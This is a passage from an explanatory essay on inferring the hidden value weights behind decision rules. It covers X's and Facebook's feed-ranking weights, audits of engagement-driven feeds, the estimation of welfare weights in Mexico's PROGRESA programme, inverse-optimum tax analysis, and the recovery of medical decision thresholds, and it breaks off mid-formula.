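The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence. For every 0.5 points that likes add to an average post's score, reports subtract less than 234 / 1,000, or about 0.23. The smallest weight in the formula, 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post, can matter more than its size suggests, because users spend some time on every post they see. If the model predicts this time in seconds, ten extra seconds add as much to the score as an 8-percentage-point rise in the probability of a like.

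But in the formula, one report still offsets 468 likes. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a report cancels a rise of 46.8 points in the chance of a like. In a rule that maximises expected outcomes, the probability already accounts for how rare reports are, so rarity doesn't justify a larger weight. A company that considered a report only as bad as ten likes would set the weight at −5 and accept that reports almost never changed the order of posts. If X chose −234 to make sure that reports did change the order, the implied value weight is 468 likes, even if nobody at X would have described it that way. Underreporting is a better argument for a large weight. If only one in a hundred of the people upset by a post reports it, each report represents a hundred bad experiences.

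A weight also affects the order only if the model predicts different probabilities for different posts. If it gave every post a 0.05% chance of being reported, every post would lose 0.117 points and the order would not change. Reports are so rare that the model has few examples to learn from, yet the order in the invented case depended on the difference between 0.1% and 0.05%.

X applies some of its value weights after summing a post's score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes several multipliers that favour some authors over others. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, so a stranger's post must score a third higher to tie with an original post from someone the user follows. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. If two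 people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

X also runs filters that remove posts altogether, and these are stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow. One spam filter is tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false alarms. X uses it to remove recommended posts from these accounts, but not posts from accounts the user follows. The same post can therefore face two decision thresholds, on the reasonable view that wrongly hiding a post is worse when the user follows its author.

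### What the angry emoji stood for

An action on a social network is a proxy for something the company cares about, as spending was for illness in the hospital programme, and a reply can express delight or fury. Facebook had this problem with its emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"). From 2017 its formula counted each of them as five likes, according to internal documents described in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that picking an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger emotional impression than a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). Members of Facebook's integrity teams worried that this would amplify anger, and managers had a mixed record of responding.

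Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the article's headline for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger, when all the emoji reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objected, noting that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. It defended the fivefold weight, arguing that a reaction people choose less often is a stronger sign of interest than a routine "like".

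Both objections are fair points about Facebook's intentions, but they don't settle how the weight affected particular posts, because a ranking depends on differences between posts. A reaction that is rare overall can still be common on the posts that provoke it, and each angry reaction on those posts counted five times as much as a like.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that in 2018 Facebook found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, "civic toxicity" and low-quality news. Reducing the weight of angry reactions limited the spread of such posts, and surveys showed that users disliked seeing the angry emoji on their own posts. Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero. It had also multiplied the scores of posts with live video by up to 600, and lowered that limit to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

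### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how Twitter's ranking changed people's feeds without using its code. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while hiding the page from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, as a chronological feed would have shown.

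Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the side they opposed (their "out-group") and how they felt about each side after reading it.

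The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets usually vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's out-group | +0.24 |
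| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

The researchers had registered their 26 outcomes in advance, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing so many. Labels from the language model GPT-4 produced similar results. One prediction failed. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought a network would keep a ranking that made people want to come back. Readers reported more of all four emotions.

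The clearest result on satisfaction is that participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The formula was meant to find what each user wants, but it added angrier and more hostile political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the out-group. But it may reinforce people's existing opinions, because the tweets they said they wanted tended to agree with them. Ranking tweets by what users say they want replaces one target variable with another, and it gives no weight to hearing the other side unless the user values that.

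This third comparison was exploratory, and the feed could draw only on tweets the researchers had already collected, so it is a rough guide to what a network could build. People also rated the tweets one by one in a survey, a calmer setting than scrolling. Because Twitter's personalised feed included tweets from strangers and the chronological one did not, the experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the wider choice of tweets.

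### Audits in 2025 and 2026

A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026 gets closer to identifying the weight responsible. It found that X's feed shows people content that conflicts with the values they say they hold, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The problem was worst when users replied to posts that provoked them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to carry disproportionate weight, according to Slashdot's summary of the report. Co-author Ziv Epstein called the result a "feedback loop of outrage baiting", in which the algorithm learns what outrages a user and shows them more of it. X showed more of this material to Democrats, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

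The published weights fit this explanation, since replies counted 27 times as much as likes in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026. Auditing behaviour and reading the code therefore point to the same part of the formula.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, and found that engagement feeds favoured individualistic values. The researchers also let participants choose which values their feed should promote. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order, and the researchers took this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion may be too strong, because a feed sorted only by values ignores whether the user cares about the subject. People might choose those values and still prefer the engagement feed.

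The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first. They judged feeds as a whole, for example by the balance of perspectives. A formula that scores each post separately can't represent that kind of preference. A later step in X's code spreads similar posts apart, which reduces repetition but doesn't necessarily balance opinions.

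### The case for engagement

The networks defend their feeds by arguing that behaviour is good evidence of what people want. Twitter's engineers wrote on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning library, that their metrics and user surveys showed people were more satisfied when the timeline put the best tweets first. They added that people had more conversations and were more likely to return. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

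This evidence deserves some weight. People may tell a survey that they want serious news and then ignore it, and a feed can't help people who don't open it. Twitter's surveys covered the whole timeline, while Milli and colleagues found dissatisfaction with political tweets, so both results could be right. Negative weights also support the defence. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the large penalty for negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

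Time spent is weaker evidence, since it would also rise if a feed exploited impulses that people would rather not indulge. The Knight Institute similarly argued that ranking by passive behaviour, such as pausing over a tweet, promotes whatever people can't help looking at. The institute was glad that the 2023 formula didn't seem to use such behaviour, but the August 2026 formula does, through its weight on viewing time.

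The defence also leaves out how the weights are chosen. Clicks and replies may reveal what a user is inclined to do, but not how many likes a reply should be worth. Someone has to set that number or choose a test to set it. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare ranking algorithms on random groups of users and keep those that bring people back. If a network sets its weights this way, the weight of 5 on replies mostly measures how well replies predict return visits, and the value judgement that matters is the choice to maximise return visits, which the list of weights doesn't show.

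### What the published code allows outsiders to check

X's disclosures have varied a good deal. In its 2023 release, Twitter withheld its training data and the prediction model's fitted parameters, citing safety and privacy in an announcement quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). But it published the separate weights on likes, replies and reports in an explanatory file. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, called these weights probably the most critical thing the release revealed.

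X released a new version of the code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers told Engadget that the release didn't offer the transparency they needed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The developers said the new system had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" (quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*). People at X therefore now write their judgements into the system mainly through the weights and the adjustments made after the sum, but X withheld the numerical weights until August.

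X's August release includes the weights, along with the filters and the code for training the model. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting some users download a summary of the labels that had limited the reach of their posts.

According to *What's missing* (2026), X has still not published the trained model's fitted numbers, the instructions for the AI system that labels posts, or several of the cut-offs for removing posts. The published weights multiply probabilities that are not public. Without the fitted numbers, nobody outside X can run an invented post through the real model to see where it ranks, as Sarah Meredith could do with an invented patient and the liver score.

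The weights also change quickly. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" rose in steps from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. He presents this as a harsher penalty, but the weight on likes rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. It did rise relative to copied links, from the equivalent of 2.2 to 2.8, because their weight stayed at 20.

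The December code also has a rule that gives posts no credit for predicted replies if X has labelled them as fishing for replies. This looks like a response to the outrage problem, or at least to its cruder forms, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force because the final switch that turns it on isn't in the public code.

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers would need access to X's servers for that check. Other auditors can only compare the code with the feeds people receive, which they would have to collect from volunteers, as Milli and colleagues did.

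## Mexico's PROGRESA cash transfers: estimating who and what a policy values

Economists who studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, knew how it ranked households and could use a randomised trial to estimate how much each household would gain, but nobody had written down the programme's weights. Björkegren and colleagues worked out the weights from the ranking and the estimated gains, and call the result a "value audit". X's feed presents the opposite problem, because outsiders can read the weights in its formula but not the predictions that those weights multiply.

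The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they met conditions such as regular school attendance and visits to a doctor. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions. Within each poor village, officials ranked households by a poverty score. To build the score, they classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per person, then looked for the combination of characteristics, such as occupation, housing materials and indigenous language, that best reproduced this classification. Village meetings reviewed the lists of eligible households and changed the status of only a few. The score was therefore built to predict poverty, and it included no estimate of how much the money would help.

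Indigenous households ranked well above others with similar income, size and education. This may be because they would benefit more, or because the programme favoured them regardless of how much they would benefit.

### The model

Björkegren and colleagues begin with the scarce-goods rule, in which a household's priority is its welfare weight times its expected benefit, and divide the benefit into parts. The social gain from paying household i is

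**G_i = w_i × (b₁ × Δ_i1 + b₂ × Δ_i2 + b₃ × Δ_i3 + a)**

The three Δ terms are the programme's treatment effects on the household's consumption per person, the days its older children miss school, and the days its young children are sick. Each b is an impact weight, the value of one unit of the corresponding outcome. The base value, a, is the value of paying the household apart from any measured effect.

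The welfare weight w_i depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, education and indigenous status of its head. Each characteristic multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. The results below are the natural logarithms of these factors, so 0 means a characteristic makes no difference and a negative number means it lowers the weight.

No real ranking follows such a formula exactly, because officials make mistakes and economists measure gains imperfectly. The model therefore adds random noise to each household's G, so that a household with a larger G is more likely to rank higher but not certain to. A model in which choices follow value plus random noise is a random utility model. With the usual assumption about the shape of the noise, the probability that household i ranks above household k is

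**exp(G_i) / (exp(G_i) + exp(G_k))**

If the two gains are equal, the probability is 50%. If G_i is larger by 1, it is 73%.

### Estimating the gains, then the weights

The government introduced PROGRESA in stages, which made a trial possible. A random draw put 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation into the programme in the summer of 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Surveys in October 1998 and November 1999 recorded what households consumed, how often children were ill and how often they missed school.

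In the first step, the economists used these data to predict each household's treatment effects. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the money, so they compared 6,784 eligible households across the two sets of villages and estimated how the effects varied with household characteristics. They left the poverty score out of this calculation because errors in the predicted gains might otherwise be correlated with the ranking they wanted to explain.

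In the second step, the economists looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, each with at least one child aged 5 or under and another aged 6 to 16. Payments to these households were almost identical, so the economists could treat each as costing the same to help. They used a ranked logit, which treats the ranking as a series of picks. The top household is picked from the full group, the next from those that remain, and so on. The model gives the probability of each pick, and a computer searches for the weights that make the whole series most likely. Only relative sizes matter, so they fixed the base value at 1 and also fixed the amount of noise.

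An example with invented numbers shows how the two steps fit together. A programme ranks households from two groups, A and B. In a trial, it raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.30 for a typical household in Group A and by 0.10 for one in Group B. Consumption is the only outcome, the base value is 1, and Group B's welfare weight is set at 1 for comparison.

To find the impact weight, the auditor compares households within Group B. Some gain 0.10 more than others because they include more working-age women, a trait the auditor assumes carries no weight of its own. The household with the larger gain ranks higher in 65% of the pairs. Under the logit formula, that implies a difference in G of ln(65/35), or about 0.6. The extra 0.10 of consumption therefore adds about 0.6 to G, so the impact weight is about 0.6/0.10, or 6.

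Households from Group A rank above households from Group B in 70% of pairs, so their G must be larger by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A typical household in Group B has a G of 6 × 0.10 + 1 = 1.6, so one in Group A must have a G of about 2.45. Without a welfare weight, the Group A household's benefit would be 6 × 0.30 + 1 = 2.8. The implied welfare weight on Group A is therefore 2.45 / 2.8, or about 0.87.

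The ranking puts Group A first most of the time, but it gives a unit of benefit to Group A less weight than the same benefit to Group B. An auditor who ignored the benefits and gave every household the base value of 1 would have reported a weight of 1.85. If the trial had found a gain of only 0.10 in Group A as well, the same ranking would have implied a weight of about 1.5.

### The results

On average, PROGRESA raised monthly consumption by about 16% (0.149 on the log scale). It reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child and had almost no effect on missed school days. The effects varied widely. Most predicted effects on consumption lie between −0.1 and 0.4 on the log scale, and indigenous households gained the most.

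The second column of the table comes from fitting the same ranking model without treatment effects, so it shows each characteristic's priority in the ranking, whatever the reason. The third column takes treatment effects into account.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight (95% interval) | Effect on the welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 16% lower |
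| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | 12% lower if income doubles |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 11% higher |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | 1.6% lower |
| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | 52% lower |

The score gave indigenous households a priority about 60 log points higher than others with the same income, size, age and education. VoxDev reports this as about 60%, but a difference of 0.606 in logarithms is a factor of 1.83. This factor applies to the priority the model assigns, not to the number of places a household moves up the list. Once the economists accounted for the larger gains of indigenous households, the welfare weight on these households was slightly lower than on others. Their higher priority was therefore due to those larger gains rather than to a higher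 value placed on their welfare.

The other characteristics changed much less. Poorer households, larger households and those whose heads had less schooling ranked high mostly because of their welfare weights. Differences in measured gains explain only a little of their priority. A statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that all households had equal weights.

### Consumption, schooling and health

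The impact weight on the logarithm of consumption is 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19. The weights on missed school days (−0.48) and sick days (−0.05) are negative, as expected, but imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues write that neither can be distinguished from zero, although the interval in their table for missed school days, −1.33 to −0.03, narrowly excludes zero.

The weight on consumption needs careful interpretation because families choose how to spend a cash transfer. If a family has already divided its budget as well as it can by its own standards, the last peso it spends on food is worth as much to it as the last peso it saves. How it splits a small transfer between food and savings then makes no difference to how much better off it feels. A government with the same priorities would care that the family received the money, which the base value captures, but would not rank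 the family higher for spending more of it now.

For outcomes that families choose, the impact weight measures how much more the ranking favours the outcome than families do. If officials had deferred to families, the weight on consumption would be zero. The positive weight is evidence of what economists call paternalism. VoxDev suggests that the designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so directed money to families who would consume it rather than save it.

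By this estimate, about 55% of the programme's average value to a household comes from the payment itself, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from better health and schooling. The last figure is surprising because policy documents named the health and education of poor children among the programme's aims. It is so low partly because the average effect on schooling was close to zero. The analysis also leaves out the conditions the government attached to the payments to pursue these aims. A value that officials apply equally to every recipient doesn't change the ranking, so no audit of the ranking could detect it.

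### How firm is the result for indigenous households?

An earlier version of the research, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), got a similar result with different methods. It estimated the treatment effects with causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches the data for types of people who respond differently. With 6,642 households, the implied weight on indigenous households was 11.7% lower than on others. The 2025 article also repeats its analysis with causal forests, with a correction for measurement error, and with eligible households only, and the results change little in each case.

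Other changes do reverse the sign. If consumption enters the model in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive, though still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. A likely reason is that an extra peso raises the logarithm of consumption more in a poorer household. If benefits are measured in pesos, the welfare weights have to account for that difference instead. Björkegren and colleagues reasonably defend the logarithm with research on self-reported well-being in Mexico, but the sign of their best-known result depends on that choice.

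The weight also becomes positive if the analyst knows only which households were eligible, not their full ranking, although the interval then nearly includes zero. Models that leave out consumption give results close to the raw ranking, as expected, because indigenous households gained most in consumption.

There is therefore good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, and that the programme did not favour them by a factor anywhere near 1.83. The evidence that it slightly disfavoured them is weaker.

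### What the method has to assume

In the invented example, the auditor found the impact weight by comparing households with the same welfare weight but different gains. That comparison requires at least one characteristic that affects how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

Without it, the welfare weights alone could explain any ranking. Someone could claim that the programme in the example placed no value on consumption and just gave Group A a welfare weight of 1.85. If every characteristic that affected the gains could also affect the welfare weights, no data would refute that claim.

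The economists assumed that, beyond a household's size and the age of its head, PROGRESA officials had no preferences about its makeup by age and sex, such as the number of men aged 55 or over or of women aged 20 to 34. These details help predict the gains. The assumption is plausible for a programme aimed at poor families with children, but it would fail if, for instance, officials wanted to help households that supported several elderly relatives.

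The method can also fail less visibly, when the five characteristics don't fully capture need. Suppose officials care only about how needy a household is, and needier households spend more of the transfer on food. Households with large gains in consumption will then rank high, and the estimates will wrongly imply that the policy values those gains. Björkegren and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, but it also applies to their own finding of paternalism, since some of the 6.07 could reflect unmeasured need rather than officials overruling parents. They advise analysts to include anything that might signal need in the welfare weights.

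An analyst who cannot justify excluding any characteristic can still fix one set of weights and estimate the other. For example, they could assume equal welfare weights and estimate the impact weights that would explain the ranking, or take the value of health from medical research and estimate the welfare weights. In versions where the economists assumed the policy valued only one outcome and gave it a low fixed weight, the implied weight on indigenous households was positive.

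The gains must also vary from household to household. If everybody gained the same amount, a policy that valued the gains would look the same as one that favoured certain people. If each household's gain in health were proportional to its gain in consumption, the ranking wouldn't show which outcome mattered.

Any outcome that the trial didn't measure counts as zero. PROGRESA families invested some of their money, which may have made their consumption gains smaller at first but larger in later years. Recipients also shared money with neighbours through gifts and loans, which would distort the weights only if some kinds of recipients shared more than others. We can't tell from the trial whether they did, because it measured only the average effect on neighbours. Leaving a characteristic out of the welfare weights causes a similar problem, since any favouritism based on it will be attributed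 to characteristics correlated with it.

The weights also depend on measured gains, while officials acted on the gains they expected. The designers set the initial rule before the trial produced results, so they could not have known how much more indigenous households would benefit. They were trying to identify poor households, and there is no evidence that anyone chose the weight of −0.174, so it is an unintended value weight.

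### Earlier work on highways and taxes

Economists had been inferring the values behind government decisions for decades. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. He looked for a decision rule that would explain its choices, including the implicit value the agency put on indirect costs and benefits.

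Most of the later research concerns income tax. In 1971, James Mirrlees showed how a government with a given set of welfare weights should set tax rates when people change how much they work in response to taxes. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites a 1977 paper by Christiansen as an example of the reverse calculation, which starts from the actual tax rates and finds the welfare weights that would make them optimal. Economists call this the inverse-optimum approach.

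*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2014) applies the inverse-optimum method to the United States, and a later revision uses every income tax return from 2012. The calculation depends on what it costs the government to make people at each income level a dollar better off. This would be one dollar if nobody changed their behaviour, but a tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65 per dollar, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. An extra dollar for low earners through the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive a larger credit.

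If the government considers its tax system the best available, moving a dollar of spending from one group to the other must bring no improvement, so the value of a dollar to each group must be proportional to what it costs the government to provide. A dollar to a low earner must therefore count about 1.77 times (1.15 / 0.65) as much as a dollar to a high earner. Hendren treats this ratio as a price, because the tax system could turn $1 for the poor into about $1.77 for the rich. He uses it to measure economic efficiency and doesn't claim that anyone holds this value.

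The result depends on estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes. Bourguignon and Spadaro did the calculation for France in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2008) and found that, under some plausible assumptions about labour supply, the richest taxpayers had a negative weight, as if the government would pay to make them worse off. That happens when tax rates are so high that cutting them would raise more revenue. The tax schedule alone can't show whether the authorities wanted to harm the rich or believed that high taxes discourage work less than the economists assumed.

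Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, start with a simplified version of the US income tax and add complications one at a time, including property taxes, effects on wages and people's failure to adjust fully to tax changes. They find that such complications can substantially change the implied weights and therefore the conclusions about which reforms would be improvements.

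The PROGRESA method extends this approach to many characteristics and several outcomes. These studies model an income tax as depending on one characteristic, income, and affecting one outcome, the money people have left to spend. Björkegren and colleagues also measure the gains in a trial, so they don't need to assume how people respond to taxes, but they do need the exclusion restriction.

### Comparing implied weights with what citizens say

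An implied weight is easier to judge when there is something to compare it with. In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 residents of Mexico. Respondents chose between giving one sum to a household and a different sum to another household that differed in a single characteristic. The relative weight can be calculated from the sums at which a respondent switched households. Someone who considers 100 pesos for an indigenous household as good as 107 pesos for another household gives indigenous households a weight of 1.07, which is about the median answer.

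The economists also audited a revised poverty score, which the government introduced in 2003 to give older and smaller households more priority.

| Characteristic | Score of 1999 | Score of 2003 | Residents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
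| Head completed middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The revision also raised the implied weight on indigenous households from below that of other households to slightly above it, although that was not its stated purpose. An official would have had trouble noticing this from the two formulas alone.

The economists describe the values behind the 1999 score as similar to those of residents. Both give more weight to poorer, larger and less educated households, but in different amounts. The score's implied penalty for education is 11 times the residents' penalty, and its bonus for each additional household member is 7 times theirs. Residents were broadly in favour of paternalism, and relative to consumption they put about three times as much weight on a missed school day as the score did, and much more on a child's sick day.

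The residents' own values are uncertain too. In a survey of 315 people, the median weight on indigenous households was about 6% lower than on others, though the margin of error was wide enough to include equal weights. Björkegren and colleagues recruited the sample from an online panel of computer users, which probably included few of the poor rural families PROGRESA was meant for. Answers given more than two decades later are also a questionable standard for a decision made in the 1990s.

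Researchers have made the same comparison for US taxes. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) ran experiments with about 4,000 Americans, whose choices involved real money. Participants saw two real people with different incomes, each of whom had received $1,500, and chose between changes to the two amounts. On average, participants gave a person 0.66 times the weight they gave someone with half the income. These weights fall with income 3 to 6 times as steeply as those Hendren inferred from the tax schedule.

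One interpretation is that tax policy doesn't reflect what citizens want. Capozza and Srinivasan estimate that 44% to 58% of the gap arises because the tax schedule gives more influence to the views of people with high incomes. Rodemeier and Sun, in *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, offer a different explanation. Their experiments also find strong concern for the poor among people of all political views, yet the same people vote for policies that redistribute less, which the researchers attribute to a dislike of redistribution by the government. If they are right, weights inferred from tax policy combine concern for the poor with dislike of government redistribution, and an auditor who read them as concern for the poor alone would underestimate that concern.

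### Designing a ranking from chosen values

The model can also be used in reverse, to produce a ranking from a set of weights and the predicted gains. Björkegren and colleagues calculated several of these rankings for PROGRESA, each covering the same number of households as the real programme. The table converts their figures for average log consumption to pesos, and all outcomes are monthly.

| Values behind the ranking | Priority of indigenous households (log) | Priority of higher income (log) | Consumption per person (pesos) | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
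|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score of 1999 | 0.606 | −0.237 | 122 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | 2.289 | −0.344 | 124 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | 124 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption matters | 2.372 | −0.375 | 124 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling matters | −0.114 | 0.303 | 121 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health matters | −0.023 | 0.178 | 121 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

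With equal welfare weights, indigenous households would rank much higher than they did, because they gain so much from the money. A government that cared only about school attendance would give priority to richer households, whose children's attendance improved more. According to the article's text, the health ranking largely keeps the priority of indigenous households, but in its figures that priority disappears. A ranking based on residents' values would have produced slightly better averages on all three outcomes than the actual score did.

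The differences in outcomes are small, probably in part because about 86% of the households in the sample were eligible, so changing the ranking could replace only a few of the recipients. The choice of values could affect the results more in a programme with places for a tenth of the candidates.

Officials could use such a table to choose between outcomes instead of arguing about how many points a household should get for its floor or roof. The table also avoids Kasy and Abebe's criticism that fairness tests take the decision-maker's objective for granted, because here people compare objectives and choose one. But the averages don't show who gains, so officials would still have to decide on the welfare weights.

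### Where else it could work

The method needs a ranking or a list of who was selected, estimates of how much different people gain, and a defensible list of the characteristics that may affect the welfare weights. VoxDev suggests applying it to vaccine distribution, university admissions and grants to small businesses. An auditor doesn't need the government's permission if the data are available. For example, a charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation plan and present the implied weights at a public hearing before the plan takes effect.

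Some decisions require a change to the formula. An employer usually wants to hire the people who will perform best, not those whose performance the job will improve most. Björkegren and colleagues explain that the auditor should then replace each person's treatment effect with the outcome expected if the employer selects them. Where helping one person costs much more than helping another, the comparison must also account for the costs.

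Applicants' knowledge of the formula can also distort the weights, because officials may give little credit for a characteristic that is easy to fake, even if they care about it a great deal. An auditor would mistake this precaution for indifference. The economists considered the risk negligible for PROGRESA because they studied the rule from its pilot stage.

Similar reasoning applies to choices between projects. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared the planned route of California's high-speed railway with alternative designs. They estimated how much each area would gain and how those gains affected votes in the 2008 referendum on the project. The planned route makes sense only if the planners put a high value on political support.

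Estimating who gains is usually the hardest part of an audit. The hospital care programme could have produced these estimates by assigning some places at random among patients with similar scores. The auditors would then not have had to assume that benefit was proportional to the number of chronic conditions. A transplant service can hardly withhold livers at random, so an auditor would have to compare patients who received transplants with patients who did not. Any unmeasured difference between the two groups would bias the estimated welfare weights.

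## Medical diagnosis: recovering the price of a missed case

An audit of diagnoses needs less information than the audit of PROGRESA, which had to estimate what every household would gain. The auditor needs only each patient's probability of disease and the decision made. The threshold formula then converts the probability at which a doctor or a program starts to act into the weight given to a missed case relative to a false alarm. This weight isn't a pure value judgement, because the harm of missing a case depends partly on how much treatment would have helped.

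Few doctors state a threshold, though. Developers may build the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm into training, which distorts the model's probabilities. A language model that answers medical questions has no written threshold. Each of these situations needs its own method of recovering the ratio.

### Working backwards from a doctor's decisions

Inverse decision theory uses a decision-maker's choices to infer how bad they consider each kind of error. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse when this is possible and how many decisions it takes. In their running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The auditor estimates each patient's risk from the same information the doctor had, then looks for the risk level at which the doctor starts treating.

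Suppose the doctor treats everyone with a risk of 8% or more and sends home everyone with a risk of 6% or less. The threshold must lie between the two, so the doctor considers one missed heart attack as bad as between 11.5 and 15.7 needless treatments.

Only decisions about patients near the threshold narrow the range. Any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, so those decisions fit every threshold between 0 and 100%. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is this clear, no method can recover the cost ratio, however many decisions the auditor observes. They give the example of a government deciding whether to quarantine travellers. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people who put public health first would disagree with people who put freedom of movement first about a traveller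 with some symptoms and no test result.

They also calculate how many decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing:

**number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)**

Here d measures how many patients have risks close to the threshold. It equals 1 if patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. When d is 1, locating the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,700. An error of one percentage point can matter a lot when the threshold is low. An estimate of 5%, for example, is consistent with a threshold of 4%, which implies a cost ratio of 24, or 6%, which implies 15.7.

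Real doctors don't use all the information in a patient's record. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and so treat two patients alike when their full records put one at 3% risk and the other at 15%. An auditor who used the full records would find the doctor's decisions inconsistent. If the auditor knows which measurements the doctor used, they can calculate each patient's risk from those alone and recover the threshold. Otherwise, the auditor has to infer both the measurements and the threshold. This is still possible under some further technical conditions, but ten times the precision can then require 100 times as many decisions instead of ten times as many.

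An auditor can also run the analysis separately for each group, such as patients with and without insurance. If the thresholds differ, the doctor weighs errors differently for the two groups. Comparing thresholds avoids the infra-marginality problem that undermines comparisons of hit rates.

The method assumes that the auditor knows the true probabilities, but Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that auditors rarely do. A doctor may see that a patient is grey and sweating but never record it. If uninsured patients arrive sicker than their records suggest, a doctor who applies the same threshold to every patient will appear to use a lower one for them.

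### Reading a weight from distorted probabilities

When developers build a cost ratio into a model's training, the evidence is in the scores. Let b be the weight on sick patients relative to healthy ones, and q the true probability of disease. Gans's formula for the score then becomes

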